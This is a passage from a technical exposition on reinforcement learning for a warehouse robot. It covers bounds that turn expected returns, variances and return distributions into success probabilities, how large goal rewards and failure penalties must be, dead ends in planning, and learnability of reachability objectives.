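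A robot that has hit someone must not receive the goal reward afterwards. Otherwise, a robot that always hits a worker on its way to the dock would have a value close to 100 despite a success probability of 0. Either ending the episode at the collision or cancelling the goal reward prevents this. If the goal reward is cancelled, the episode can continue, because S already allows for a failed episode that collects incidental reward forever.

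The formula for S is wrong if r_max is negative. Suppose the robot loses one point at every step. At γ = 0.99, r_max/(1 − γ) is −100, which is the return of an episode that never ends. But an episode in which the robot hits someone after 10 steps has a return of −9.6. If every episode ends this way, V is −9.6, and the conversion with a = −100 and b = 100 gives a "guaranteed" success probability of 45% for a robot that always fails. When the robot loses points at every step, the safe choice is a = 0.

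For a similar reason, a heavy collision penalty usually does not lower *a*. The robot can also fail by driving around forever, and then it never receives the penalty.

### When the bound is exact

The general conversion gives exactly p only if every successful episode returns b and every failed episode returns a. With b = R and γ below 1, a successful episode returns b only if the robot starts at the dock. With a = S, a failed episode returns a only if it lasts forever and earns r_max at every step. If the robot starts on a fixed square outside the dock, the bound therefore equals p only when the robot never docks and always earns the maximum incidental reward, in which case both are zero.

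Any useful bound of this form is therefore loose to some degree, and part of the slack comes from discounting. Take a policy that always docks in exactly k steps and earns r_max at each of them. Its value is

V = (1 − γ^k) × S + γ^k × R

so V − S is γ^k × (R − S), and the bound is γ^k. The goal reward has cancelled out. At γ = 0.99, a policy of this kind that takes 100 steps has a guaranteed success probability of 36.6%, whether the goal ratio is 2 or 2 million, although it never fails.

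If the policy earns no incidental reward, the bound is lower:

γ^k − (1 − γ^k)/(ρ − 1)

For k = 20, the bound is 63.6% at a ratio of 2, 79.8% at 10 and 81.6% at 100. Raising the ratio shrinks the second term, but the bound never exceeds γ^k, which is 81.8% here.

Knowing the minimum distance d to the goal tightens the bound. The version with γ^d in the denominator is exact for a policy that earns r_max at every step, takes exactly d steps whenever it succeeds, and otherwise never stops. For other policies, only the delay beyond d steps loosens the bound.

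### A larger goal reward or a separate critic

Let W be the value that the same policy would have if the goal paid 1 point and nothing else paid anything. This is the discounted 0/1 value from the previous section, and it is never more than p. Let I be the policy's average discounted incidental reward. Then V = R × W + I, and a little algebra gives

(V − S)/(R − S) = W − (S × (1 − W) − I)/(R − S)

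A policy with this W can earn at most S × (1 − W) in incidental reward, since a failed episode earns at most S and a successful one at most (1 − γ^τ) × S. The subtracted term is therefore the amount by which the policy's incidental reward falls short of this maximum, divided by R − S. It is never negative, so the bound from the mixed return is never higher than W. For a fixed policy, the bound approaches W as R grows.

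Many designers choose a very large R, and An and colleagues give 9999 as typical. With S = 50, that makes the goal ratio about 200, and the bound is within 0.5 percentage points of W if I is not negative. An and colleagues warn that designers may also give other states similarly large rewards. This raises S along with R, so the ratio may not improve. How large the ratio has to be for the best policy to pursue the goal is a separate question.

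A separate critic for W doesn't require knowing S. It also leaves the rewards unchanged, whereas raising R before training gives less weight to electricity and everything else the designer wanted the robot to consider. If the policy is already trained, raising R would require a new critic anyway, so the engineer may as well train it on the 0/1 reward.

Raising R does not necessarily make the bound less sensitive to errors in the critic. With R = 100 and S = 50, an error of 5 points in V shifts the bound by 10 percentage points. With R = 1,000, the same error shifts it by 0.5 percentage points, but a critic predicting larger numbers may also make larger errors. If its error grows to 50 points, the bound shifts by 5.3 percentage points. When there is no incidental reward, Yang and colleagues prove that multiplying the goal reward by a constant multiplies the value by the same constant, so the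 scaling adds no information about success.

Pan and colleagues found that the 0/1 reward gives a poor training signal. This matters most early in training, when the robot seldom docks and incidental rewards can guide it towards the goal. Once a policy docks in most episodes, a 0/1 critic has plenty of successes to learn from. It is therefore reasonable to train the policy on a mixed reward and then train a 0/1 critic to evaluate it. Pan and colleagues use separate critics even during training, one for reaching the goal safely and another for costs.

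The mixed conversion is still useful when a separate critic is not an option. For example, a buyer may know the value of a robot's policy, the goal reward and the maximum reward per step, but have no way to run the policy.

### An upper bound on the success probability

A low value can show that a policy is bad. Suppose a successful episode returns at least c and a failed one at least e, with e below c. Then V is at least p × c + (1 − p) × e, and so

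p ≤ (V − e) / (c − e)

The three policies in the first section all had a value of 60, with R = 100 and no discounting. Suppose the total incidental reward of an episode always lies between −30 and 60. A failed episode then returns between −30 and 60, and a successful one between 70 and 160. The lower bound on p is (60 − 60)/(160 − 60) = 0, and the upper bound is (60 + 30)/(70 + 30) = 0.9. Policies B and C have success probabilities of 0 and 0.9, so neither bound could be tighter.

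With discounting, the upper bound requires a time limit, because a success that comes late enough adds almost nothing to the value. Suppose every success comes within T steps, and a step costs at most m points. Write M for m/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted total of penalties. The upper bound is then

p ≤ (V + M) / (γ^T × (R + M))

For V = 20, R = 100, γ = 0.99 and T = 20, the upper bound is 24.5% if there are no penalties. If each step can incur a half-point penalty, M is 50 and the bound rises to 57%. Possible penalties weaken the upper bound just as possible incidental gains weaken the lower one.

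A robot with V = 80, a goal ratio of 2, no penalties and a limit of 20 steps succeeds with a probability between 60% and 97.8%. An inspector could use these bounds to reject the robot for a job that requires 99%, but not to approve it for one that requires 90%.

### What the variance adds

A value of 80 might come from a mixture of returns of 100 and 50, or from returns that are all close to 80. Both cases have the same mean, but we can tell them apart if we also know the variance. If every return is exactly 80 and a failed episode returns at most 50, the robot never fails.

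The relevant result is *Cantelli's inequality*, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies to the total cost of an episode. If a quantity has variance σ², it exceeds its mean by λ or more with probability at most

σ² / (σ² + λ²)

The same limit applies to falling below the mean by λ or more. A failed episode returns at most a, which is V − a below the mean. So if V is greater than a,

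p ≥ (V − a)² / (σ² + (V − a)²)

For V = 80 and a = 50, this bound is 90% if the standard deviation σ is 10, 69% if it is 20, and 50% if it is 30. The bound from the mean alone was 60%. Cantelli's inequality gives the better bound whenever σ² is less than (b − V) × (V − a), which here means σ below 24.5.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* cites a 2005 result by Bertsimas and Popescu that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's inequality if the quantity can take any real value. The robot's return cannot exceed 100, but this limit does not allow a tighter bound when σ is 10. A robot that returns 50 in 10% of episodes and 83.3 in the rest has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. If the returns of 50 are failures, its success probability is exactly 90%.

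Calculating the variance requires a second recursion. Write Q for the average of the squared return. With V′ and Q′ for the values of V and Q in the next state,

Q = average of (r² + 2γ × r × V′ + γ² × Q′)

and σ² = Q − V². An engineer can train a second critic to approximate Q, though its errors then affect the bound as well.

High success probabilities require a very small variance. To certify a failure probability of at most δ, V has to exceed a by at least

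σ × √((1 − δ)/δ)

This is 4.4 standard deviations for a failure probability of 5% and 9.9 for 1%. With V = 80 and a = 50, certifying a 99% success probability therefore requires a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026) uses the same multiplier to design policies for a group of agents so that, with a required probability, enough of them are in a target region. If the variance is zero, its condition reduces to checking the mean.

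The return can also vary for harmless reasons, such as how long the robot waits for a lift or how many shelves it scans on the way. In Cantelli's inequality, all of this variation counts as possible evidence of failure. With a 0/1 reward and no discounting, the return varies only with success or failure, so its variance is p × (1 − p) and the inequality gives exactly p.

### What the whole distribution adds

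The *distribution* of the return gives the probability that it falls below any chosen level. Since a failed episode never returns more than a,

p ≥ P(return > a)

Suppose a robot with a goal ratio of 2 succeeds in 96% of episodes, returning 82 each time, and fails in 4%, returning 32. Its value is again 80, and its standard deviation is 9.8. The lower bound on p depends on how much the engineer knows:

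| Known about the return | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| Mean | 60% |
| Mean and variance | 90.4% |
| Average of the worst 6.3% of episodes | 93.7% |
| Whole distribution | 96% |

The third row uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The worst 6.3% of this robot's episodes have an average return of 50.3. That average could not exceed 50 if at least 6.3% of episodes failed, so fewer than 6.3% fail.

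Knowing the distribution of the return can also remove the slack that comes from discounting. Suppose no reward is negative and every success comes within T steps. If γ^T × R is greater than S, every success returns more than S and no failure does, so P(return > S) is exactly p. At γ = 0.99, this condition holds for successes of up to 68 steps with a goal ratio of 2, 229 steps with a ratio of 10 and 527 with a ratio of 200. The mean return of a policy that always docks in 68 steps can give a bound of at most 50.5%, however large the goal reward is. A larger R is therefore far more useful when the distribution of the return is known than when only the mean is. An and colleagues use an inequality close to γ^T × R > S as a condition on the design of the reward.

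*R2L* (2025) describes training a policy directly on the probability that its return reaches a threshold. The method adds the amount still needed to the state. If the robot needs a return above x and receives r at the next step, it needs a return above (x − r)/γ from the following state. Suppose the threshold is 50 and γ = 0.99. If the robot earns the maximum half point from scanning, the amount still needed is (50 − 0.5)/0.99, which is 50 again. If it earns nothing, the amount rises to 50.5. Scanning therefore never brings the robot closer to the threshold, and only docking can satisfy it. After 69 steps of earning nothing, the robot needs slightly more than 100 points, so docking no longer counts as a success. The drawback of this method is a larger state space, since the policy has to learn what to do for every amount still needed.

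*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also includes a running budget in the state, and it treats the transition probabilities as unknown. The algorithm uses a simulator to draw the same number of sample transitions for each state and action, then constructs from them a set of plausible models, which can include transitions absent from the samples. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose certificates meet the required probabilities. Each certificate bounds the probability of exceeding the budget, so the algorithm does not need Markov's or Cantelli's inequality to convert an average into a probability.

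An engineer may also calculate the return distribution from a simplified model because the full one is too slow. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, study this for robots that cannot observe their state directly and must act on a probability distribution over possible states. For a task with a fixed number of steps, they show that the two models' probabilities that the total return is at most some level differ by no more than the sum, over the steps, of the average distance between the models' predictions for the next step.

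If that distance averages 0.001 at each of 20 steps, the probabilities differ by at most 0.02, and a lower bound of 96% from the simplified model becomes 94% for the full one. Over 1,000 steps, the same average distance would allow a difference of 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Pariente and Indelman also prove a tighter version that counts only the runs whose return so far is low enough to finish at or below the chosen level.

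They use these limits mainly to bound the CVaR. If the two distributions never differ by more than 1 percentage point, the worst 10% of episodes in the full model can be no worse than the worst 9% in the simplified model plus another 1% with the lowest possible return. For the robot in the table, whose lowest possible return is 0, this gives an average of at least 53.8, which implies a success probability above 90%. Subtracting 1 percentage point directly from the 96% gives a tighter bound of 95%. The CVaR is more informative when it matters how bad the failures are, but it isn't needed to bound the success probability.

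*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2026) adds a bound from a batch of simulated returns. If the two models' distributions differ by at most ε, the real return exceeds the largest of N simulated returns with probability at most 1/(N + 1) + ε. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the real return falling below the smallest. With 99 simulations and a perfect model, the limit is 1%. This probability is taken over both the simulations and the real episode, so 99 simulated returns above 50 do not prove that the robot fails at most 1% of the time. After 99 successful runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is 3.0% at 95% confidence.

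## How large the goal reward must be for the best policy to pursue the goal

The conversion takes a policy as given, but the size of the goal reward also determines which policy is best, and therefore which policy a training algorithm searches for. If the warehouse robot can collect more reward by scanning shelves than by docking, perfect training will produce a robot that never docks.

### A planner with a perfect model

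An and colleagues study this question for a robot that plans again after every move. The robot uses a model of its environment to look a fixed number of moves ahead, called the *horizon*. It finds the sequence of moves with the highest total discounted reward and makes the first one. The environment is deterministic, the model predicts every reward correctly, and no reward is negative.

The robot is supposed to reach the goal within J steps. If it can get there in that time, its plan will include the goal whenever

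γ^J × R > the return of every plan that misses the goal

A plan that reaches the goal within J steps earns at least γ^J × R, since its other rewards cannot be negative. It therefore earns more than every plan that misses the goal. An and colleagues also show that if some plan that misses the goal earns at least as much as every plan that reaches it, the robot may choose that plan, and its probability of success is below 1.

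This condition is easy to meet. With γ = 0.999, J = 10 and at most 1 point per step, a policy can earn at most 9.96 points in ten steps spent away from the goal, so any goal reward above about 10.1 is large enough.

An and colleagues extend the result to several goals in order of preference, such as a loading dock and a less important charging station. The least preferred goal must satisfy the condition above, and the reward for every other goal must be more than J times the reward for any goal below it. If J = 10 and the reward for the charging station is 100, the reward for the dock must be more than 1,000. The reward for a third goal ranked above the dock would have to be more than 10,000, so the required rewards grow exponentially with the number of goals.

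The factor J accounts for a robot that sits at the charging station for the whole horizon, but not for the smaller discount on earlier rewards. At γ = 0.9, ten steps at the charging station earn 651 points. A dock worth 1,001 points that the robot reaches on its tenth move adds only 388, so the robot would choose the charging station. To satisfy a corrected version of the condition at this discount factor, the dock's reward has to be about 19 times the charging station's reward per step.

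### Waiting forever beside the goal

The single-goal condition has a different problem. It ensures that the current plan includes the goal, but the robot makes only the first move of each plan.

Suppose the robot stands next to a goal worth 500 points and earns 1 point for every step it waits there. It looks ten moves ahead, and γ is 0.999. An and colleagues pay the reward for entering a state on the move that enters it, so the goal is worth the full 500 if the robot enters at once. These are some of its options:

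| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Enter now | 500.0 |
| Wait once, then enter | 500.5 |
| Wait nine times, then enter | 504.5 |
| Wait ten times | 10.0 |

The condition holds easily, because γ^J × R is 495 and a plan that misses the goal earns at most 10. This ensures that the best plan enters the goal, but the plan does so only on the tenth move. The robot therefore waits once and plans again. Since its position hasn't changed, it finds the same plan and waits again every time, so it never enters the goal.

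Waiting for one step earns 1 point but reduces the goal reward by 0.1%, which is half a point in this example. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when the goal reward exceeds 1,000, the incidental ceiling S. The goal ratio here is 0.5.

For a goal d moves away, within the horizon, it is enough that

γ^(d−1) × R > S

To see why, let U be the return of the robot's best plan. Its next move gives a reward of at most (1 − γ) × S. After that move, the robot can still follow the rest of the plan, and the horizon extends one step further, which cannot reduce the return. The new U is therefore at least (U − (1 − γ) × S)/γ. Subtracting S from both sides shows that the excess of U over S grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with every move that doesn't reach the goal. But no plan can return more than R, so the excess cannot keep growing, and the robot must reach the goal.

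The goal reward must exceed 1,000 if the robot is next to the goal and about 1,009 if the goal is ten moves away. That is about 100 times what the original condition required. Even then, detours that earn reward can still delay the robot. With R = 1,100 and a goal ten moves away, the argument guarantees only that the robot arrives within 104 moves.

The designer could instead keep the deadline fixed and shorten the horizon by one move at each step. A robot next to the 500-point goal would then wait for nine moves and enter on the tenth.

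### Whether randomness rules out certainty

In some random environments, though not all, a reward can guarantee success with probability 1. Suppose a worker directs the robot at random into one of two aisles, and both lead to the dock within ten moves. A robot that keeps driving is certain to arrive on time. An and colleagues overlook such cases when they state that no reward can guarantee success with probability 1 if the environment is not deterministic.

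Certainty may also be possible without a deadline. If a door opens with probability 0.9 at each attempt, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1, although no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough. A random event rules out certainty if the robot can neither avoid it nor recover from it, as with the locked shutter that limited every policy to a success probability of 0.7.

### Penalties for failure

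A designer can penalize failure instead of raising the reward for success. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study how large this penalty must be in a deterministic environment. Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a robot skids on an oil patch and cannot stop before it hits someone. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a known number of steps, T.

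They prove that a finite threshold then exists. With any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where this is possible. The policy is also optimal for the original task among the policies that never fail. If all other rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and a safe policy may earn nothing, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

r_max × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T+1)) / γ^(T+1)

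The sum is the most reward the robot can collect before it fails, and the denominator corrects for the delay before it receives the penalty. With T = 10 and r_max = 1, the threshold is 12.7 at γ = 0.99, 22.9 at γ = 0.9, and 4,095 at γ = 0.5. The threshold grows exponentially with T, so a robot that discounts heavily and skids for a long time needs a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. A designer who knows that the oil patch always leads to a collision should penalise reaching the oil patch.

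Looking further ahead can raise the threshold as well as lower it. One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf that loses points until it gets to the far end, but gains points while it falls off the edge. The time scale of its discounting is the time over which a reward shrinks to 37% of its value. If falling takes 1 second and crossing the shelf takes 5, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 59 for a time scale of 0.2 seconds, 4.4 for 1 second and 5.4 for 10 seconds. A robot that looks further ahead gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the points it will lose on the way across.

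The required size also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the right point in its orbit, any positive penalty for failure was enough. When they instead rewarded it for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty needed was 111, although the reward was only 1 point per step. The satellite could also earn this reward while passing through the right distance on the way to a crash.

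Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar threshold for a robot that pays a penalty C at every step after a failure, forever. If failure comes within H steps of the point of no return, C has to exceed

(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is 0.106 per step. The discounted total is 10.6, close to the single penalty of 12.7 above. Massiani and colleagues' formula gives the higher figure because it allows two more steps of reward before the penalty.

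Thomas and colleagues based a training algorithm on this formula. It learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, its returns were similar to or higher than those of several methods that do not learn a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. Fixing C at a higher value reduced the violations further but slowed learning. The proof assumes that the model's predictions always include the true next state. This may not hold for a learned model, so the experiments are evidence that the penalty is useful in practice but do not confirm the guarantee.

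### When some risk is acceptable

A penalty works less well when the designer wants to allow a small risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.1 and a choice between a safe action that gives no reward and a dangerous action that gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The best policy within their limit on discounted risk takes the dangerous action with probability 0.1. If the penalty is below 10, the optimal policy always takes the dangerous action, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so every mixture of them is optimal, including one that always fails. No penalty therefore makes the mixture the designer wants the only optimal policy.

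Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their formula to random environments and run into a related difficulty. They class an action as dangerous if the robot will later fail with at least some threshold probability, whatever it does next. To separate dangerous actions from acceptable ones, the derivation requires that γ^H times the probability that a dangerous action causes a failure within H steps exceed the threshold. But they note that this probability can be no higher than the threshold, and γ^H is less than 1, so no penalty satisfies their condition. An action with a risk just below the threshold is almost as likely to incur the penalty as one with a risk just above it, so even a heavy penalty hardly separates them.

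### The gap between two policies

The same difficulty affects goal rewards. Leave out discounting and compare two policies for the warehouse robot. The cautious one has the higher success probability, and the bold one earns more incidental reward. The value of each is its success probability times R, plus its average incidental reward. The cautious policy therefore has the higher value only if

R × (gap in success probability) > incidental reward forgone

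Suppose the cautious robot docks in 95% of episodes and scans nothing, while the bold robot docks in 90% and earns 50 points from scanning. Their docking probabilities differ by 0.05, so the goal reward R must exceed 50/0.05 = 1,000 for the cautious robot to have the higher value. With a goal reward of 100, the bold robot has a value of 140 and the cautious one only 95.

If the bold robot instead docks in 94.9% of episodes, the gap is 0.001 and R must exceed 50,000. The typical reward of 9999 that An and colleagues mention is enough for the larger gap, but it is too small for a gap of 0.001 because it adds only 10 points to the cautious robot's advantage.

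In a deterministic environment, a policy succeeds either always or never. The gap between a successful and an unsuccessful policy is therefore 1, so a goal ratio only slightly above 1 was enough for the planner. If an episode can give at most 50 incidental points, the two gaps above require ratios of 20 and 1,000.

The goal reward R determines how much incidental reward a gain in success probability is worth. At R = 100, one percentage point of success probability is worth 1 incidental point. If the designer agrees with this trade-off, the bold robot is the right choice. Trouble arises when the designer picks a large round number believing that success will then always take priority over incidental reward.

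Discounting adds a problem that no goal reward can solve. The relevant gap becomes the difference in the discounted 0/1 value W, and W can be higher for a quick, dangerous policy than for a slow, reliable one. When it is, raising R only increases the dangerous policy's advantage.

### A formula based on the smallest gap

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, apply the gap argument to failure penalties in undiscounted tasks. They consider only policies that are certain to end the episode eventually. For rewards in a range that includes zero, the size of their *Minmax penalty* is

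(r_max − r_min) × D / C

or −r_min if that is larger. The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any such policy from any state. The *controllability* C compares two policies by their probabilities of ending safely, in the state where these differ most, and takes the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. A less safe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in other rewards, and dividing by C gives the penalty that outweighs this gain.

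The smallest example has one action that leads to safety with probability 1 − x and another that does so with probability x. The controllability C is |1 − 2x|, so the factor 1/C is 1 at x = 0, 10 at x = 0.45 and 500 at x = 0.499. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the robot has less influence over its safety.

The penalty can be larger than necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as exact and state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. For example, a robot that can either dock for 1 point or hit someone for 0 will dock without any penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of 1. The formula also fails when two different policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same dock, because C is then zero. Counting only differences above zero avoids this problem.

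In practice, nobody can calculate D and C for a large task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the penalty with the difference between the highest and lowest values that the critic has predicted so far, which amounts to assuming that C is 1. They tested the method in a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.25. The theory sets no upper limit on the penalty, but larger penalties made training take longer.

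They also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, modified so that any collision ends the episode. They compared the algorithm TRPO with the learned penalty against TRPO without it and two methods that limit safety costs. They report that robots trained with the learned penalty completed their tasks while avoiding hazards, whereas the earlier methods often violated the safety constraints. The theorem does not explain this success, because the method assumes C = 1 and C may be far smaller in these environments.

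### Why no ratio works everywhere

For any goal ratio, there is an environment where the policy with the highest expected reward is not the one most likely to succeed. For a ratio of one million, an example is an environment with two policies whose success probabilities differ by one in two million, where the less reliable policy earns the maximum incidental reward and the other earns none. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's probabilities therefore cannot choose a ratio that is always large enough.

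A large enough reward exists for any single undiscounted problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that the total incidental reward is bounded. Such a problem has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and at least one of them is optimal. Because there are finitely many, the smallest shortfall among those that miss the best success probability is greater than zero. If the goal reward exceeds the largest possible difference in total incidental reward divided by this shortfall, the optimal policy has the highest possible success probability.

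The shortfall can be extremely small. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on any nonzero difference between the success probabilities of two such policies. For a problem with ten states, two actions and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the limit is about 10⁻⁵⁸. A goal ratio of 10⁵⁸ would therefore be large enough for every problem of that size, but no critic could learn from it. The shortfall is usually much larger than this limit, but finding out how large requires knowing a good deal about the environment.

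### Dead ends in planning

This problem also arises in automated planning, where policies are chosen to minimize expected cost. The standard model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. This assumption fails if there are *dead ends*, states from which the goal cannot be reached. Any policy that might enter a dead end has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot be used to rank such policies. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two ways to deal with this.

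One approach is to charge a finite penalty for failure. This suits a traveller who may miss a concert, since the loss is only the price of the ticket. But if the penalty applies only in dead ends, a state with a small chance of success can have a higher expected cost than a dead end, because the traveller incurs the cost of trying and usually the penalty as well. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and incur the penalty at once. This is equivalent to adding an action that leads straight to the goal at a cost equal to the penalty, so existing planning algorithms can solve the problem.

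The alternative treats failure as infinitely bad, as it is for climbers on Mount Everest. The planner first finds the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, then chooses, among the policies that achieve it, the one with the lowest average cost over successful attempts. Under this rule, no cost can outweigh even the smallest gain in success probability, so a robot would use any amount of electricity to raise its chance of docking by one in a billion.

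Kolobov and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, the two methods have the same optimal policies once the finite penalty exceeds some threshold. To show what happens at a lower penalty, they compare an action that costs 3 and always reaches the goal with one that costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so both are optimal. The gap argument gives the same result, since the penalty times the gap of 0.5 equals the safe action's extra cost of 2.

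The researchers know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say it is usually easy to guess by looking at the problem. In their experiments on 21 standard planning problems, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was also optimal under the infinite penalty, and solving the problems was at least ten times as fast as with the infinite penalty. The researchers could inspect the structure of these problems beforehand, which is seldom possible when a robot has to learn about its environment.

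### Why discounted rewards cannot replace the goal

With discounting, more elaborate rewards still cannot guarantee that an optimal policy has the highest possible probability of reaching the goal if the designer chooses them without knowing the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for any procedure that takes the states, the actions and the goal, and produces a discount factor and a set of rewards, which may depend on what has happened earlier in the episode. Such a procedure *preserves optimality* if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the rewards also has the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. No procedure of this kind preserves optimality, and the same is true for the task of avoiding an unsafe set.

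When the only reward is for reaching the goal, discounting can give a dangerous route a higher value than a safe one. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to its dock. The safe route goes through a sticky door that opens with probability 0.005 at each step, so the robot always gets through eventually. On the dangerous route, the robot docks in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise hits someone. At γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 gives the safe route a value of 0.331 and the dangerous route a value of 0.495.

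Raising γ to 0.999 makes the safe route optimal, with a value of 0.833. But if the door opens with probability 0.0005, that value falls to 0.333 and the dangerous route is optimal again. Any discount factor below 1 leads to the wrong choice if the door is unlikely enough to open. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves that more complicated rewards do not avoid this problem.

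Replacing the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an infinite run works. If the robot receives 1 point at every step after it has docked, its long-run average is 1 in a successful episode and 0 otherwise, however long it waited at the door, so the expected average equals the success probability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards for a much wider class of tasks, including those that require the robot to visit several places repeatedly. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the accompanying learning method solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1 and does not indicate when the policy has become optimal.

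### Learning to reach a goal from experience

Even with the right objective, we cannot know in advance how much experience a robot needs to learn a task by trial and error. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which requires an algorithm to produce nearly optimal policies after a number of bad attempts that depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy and confidence. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) studies tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot eventually docks and never hits anyone". The paper proves that such a task is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the robot has succeeded.

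Suppose the robot must choose between two doors, one that opens with probability one in a billion at each step and one that never opens. Waiting at the first door eventually succeeds with probability 1, and waiting at the second succeeds with probability 0. After a million attempts at each door, the robot has almost certainly seen neither open. However many attempts an algorithm makes, the first door could open too rarely for the algorithm to see it. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, trace the impossibility to the fact that a tiny change in the probabilities can change which policy is best.

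Svoboda and colleagues ask the user for one more number, a limit on the *expected conditional distance*. This is the average number of steps to the goal, with unsuccessful episodes counted as zero. The robot then has to compete only with policies that meet the limit, so it can abandon an attempt that has gone on for much longer than the limit. The user can base the limit on how long they are willing to wait, so it requires no assumptions about the environment. The amount of experience their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the limit and the size of the problem.

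Some dependence on this distance is provably unavoidable, and the distance can be huge even in a small environment. If a robot has to make ten advances in a row, each of which succeeds with probability 0.1, and returns to the start whenever one fails, it needs at least ten billion steps on average.

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm for the case without any such limit. PAC learning was already known to be possible when the algorithm is given the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment. Their algorithm instead guesses this probability and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it assumes that the smallest probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ and gathers enough experience to find a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best success probability, with a chance of error of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

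From some stage on, the guess is low enough to be correct and 2⁻ᵏ is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best is optimal. The error probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong, and the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. Earlier results for such tasks guaranteed only that the success probability would approach the best possible.

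This does not contradict the impossibility result, because nobody knows in advance when that stage will come, and there is no sign that it has passed. In tests on nine standard problems, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. The algorithm also calculates upper and lower bounds on the best success probability. On the one problem discussed in detail, these bounds began to converge only around stage 16, and the robot had an optimal policy long before the algorithm could show that the policy was good.

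An optimal policy also need not be reliable. On one of the nine problems, a model of a network protocol, the highest achievable probability of reaching the target is 0, and the algorithm correctly returned a policy that never reaches it.

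## From expected violations to the probability of a wholly safe episode

In most of the examples so far, a collision ended the episode. A robot can break other safety rules without ending the episode, for example by exceeding a speed limit or coming within half a metre of a worker. *Constrained reinforcement learning* handles such rules by assigning a cost to every unsafe step. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit. However, the warehouse's operator usually wants to limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step.

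The expected number of violations does not determine the probability that an episode is wholly safe. Suppose each episode has 100 steps and the robot is safe at 99% of them on average. If it is unsafe at every step of one episode in 100 and safe in the rest, 99% of episodes are wholly safe. If it is instead unsafe at exactly one step in every episode, no episode is wholly safe.

### Counting unsafe steps

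Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. A violation means that N is at least 1, so Markov's inequality gives

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[N]

This is the *union bound*, because E[N] is the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe. It holds no matter how strongly violations at different steps depend on each other.

If an episode has n steps and the average share of safe steps is s, then E[N] is n × (1 − s), and

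P(wholly safe episode) ≥ 1 − n × (1 − s)

The probability of a violation during an episode of n steps is at most δ if s, the average share of safe steps, is at least 1 − δ/n. For 100 steps and a δ of 5%, an average share of 0.9995 is enough, or one unsafe step in 2,000.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this result and use it for training. They saw no straightforward way to train a policy on the probability of a violation, although an engineer can estimate that probability by running the policy. The average share of safe steps is easier to work with because it equals the expected return when every safe step gives a reward of 1/n, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can increase.

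The theorem assumes that some policy is wholly safe with probability at least 1 − δ/n, which is 99.95% in the example. This ensures that at least one policy meets the constraint, but the assumption is stronger than necessary. A policy that takes a single unsafe step in 5% of episodes and none in the others also meets the constraint, because its average share of safe steps is 0.9995.

There is a limit in the other direction too. A wholly safe episode has a share of 1, so the average share is never below the probability of a wholly safe episode. For 100 steps, this gives the following ranges:

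| Average share of safe steps | Probability of a wholly safe episode |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99% to 99.99% |
| 0.9995 | 95% to 99.95% |
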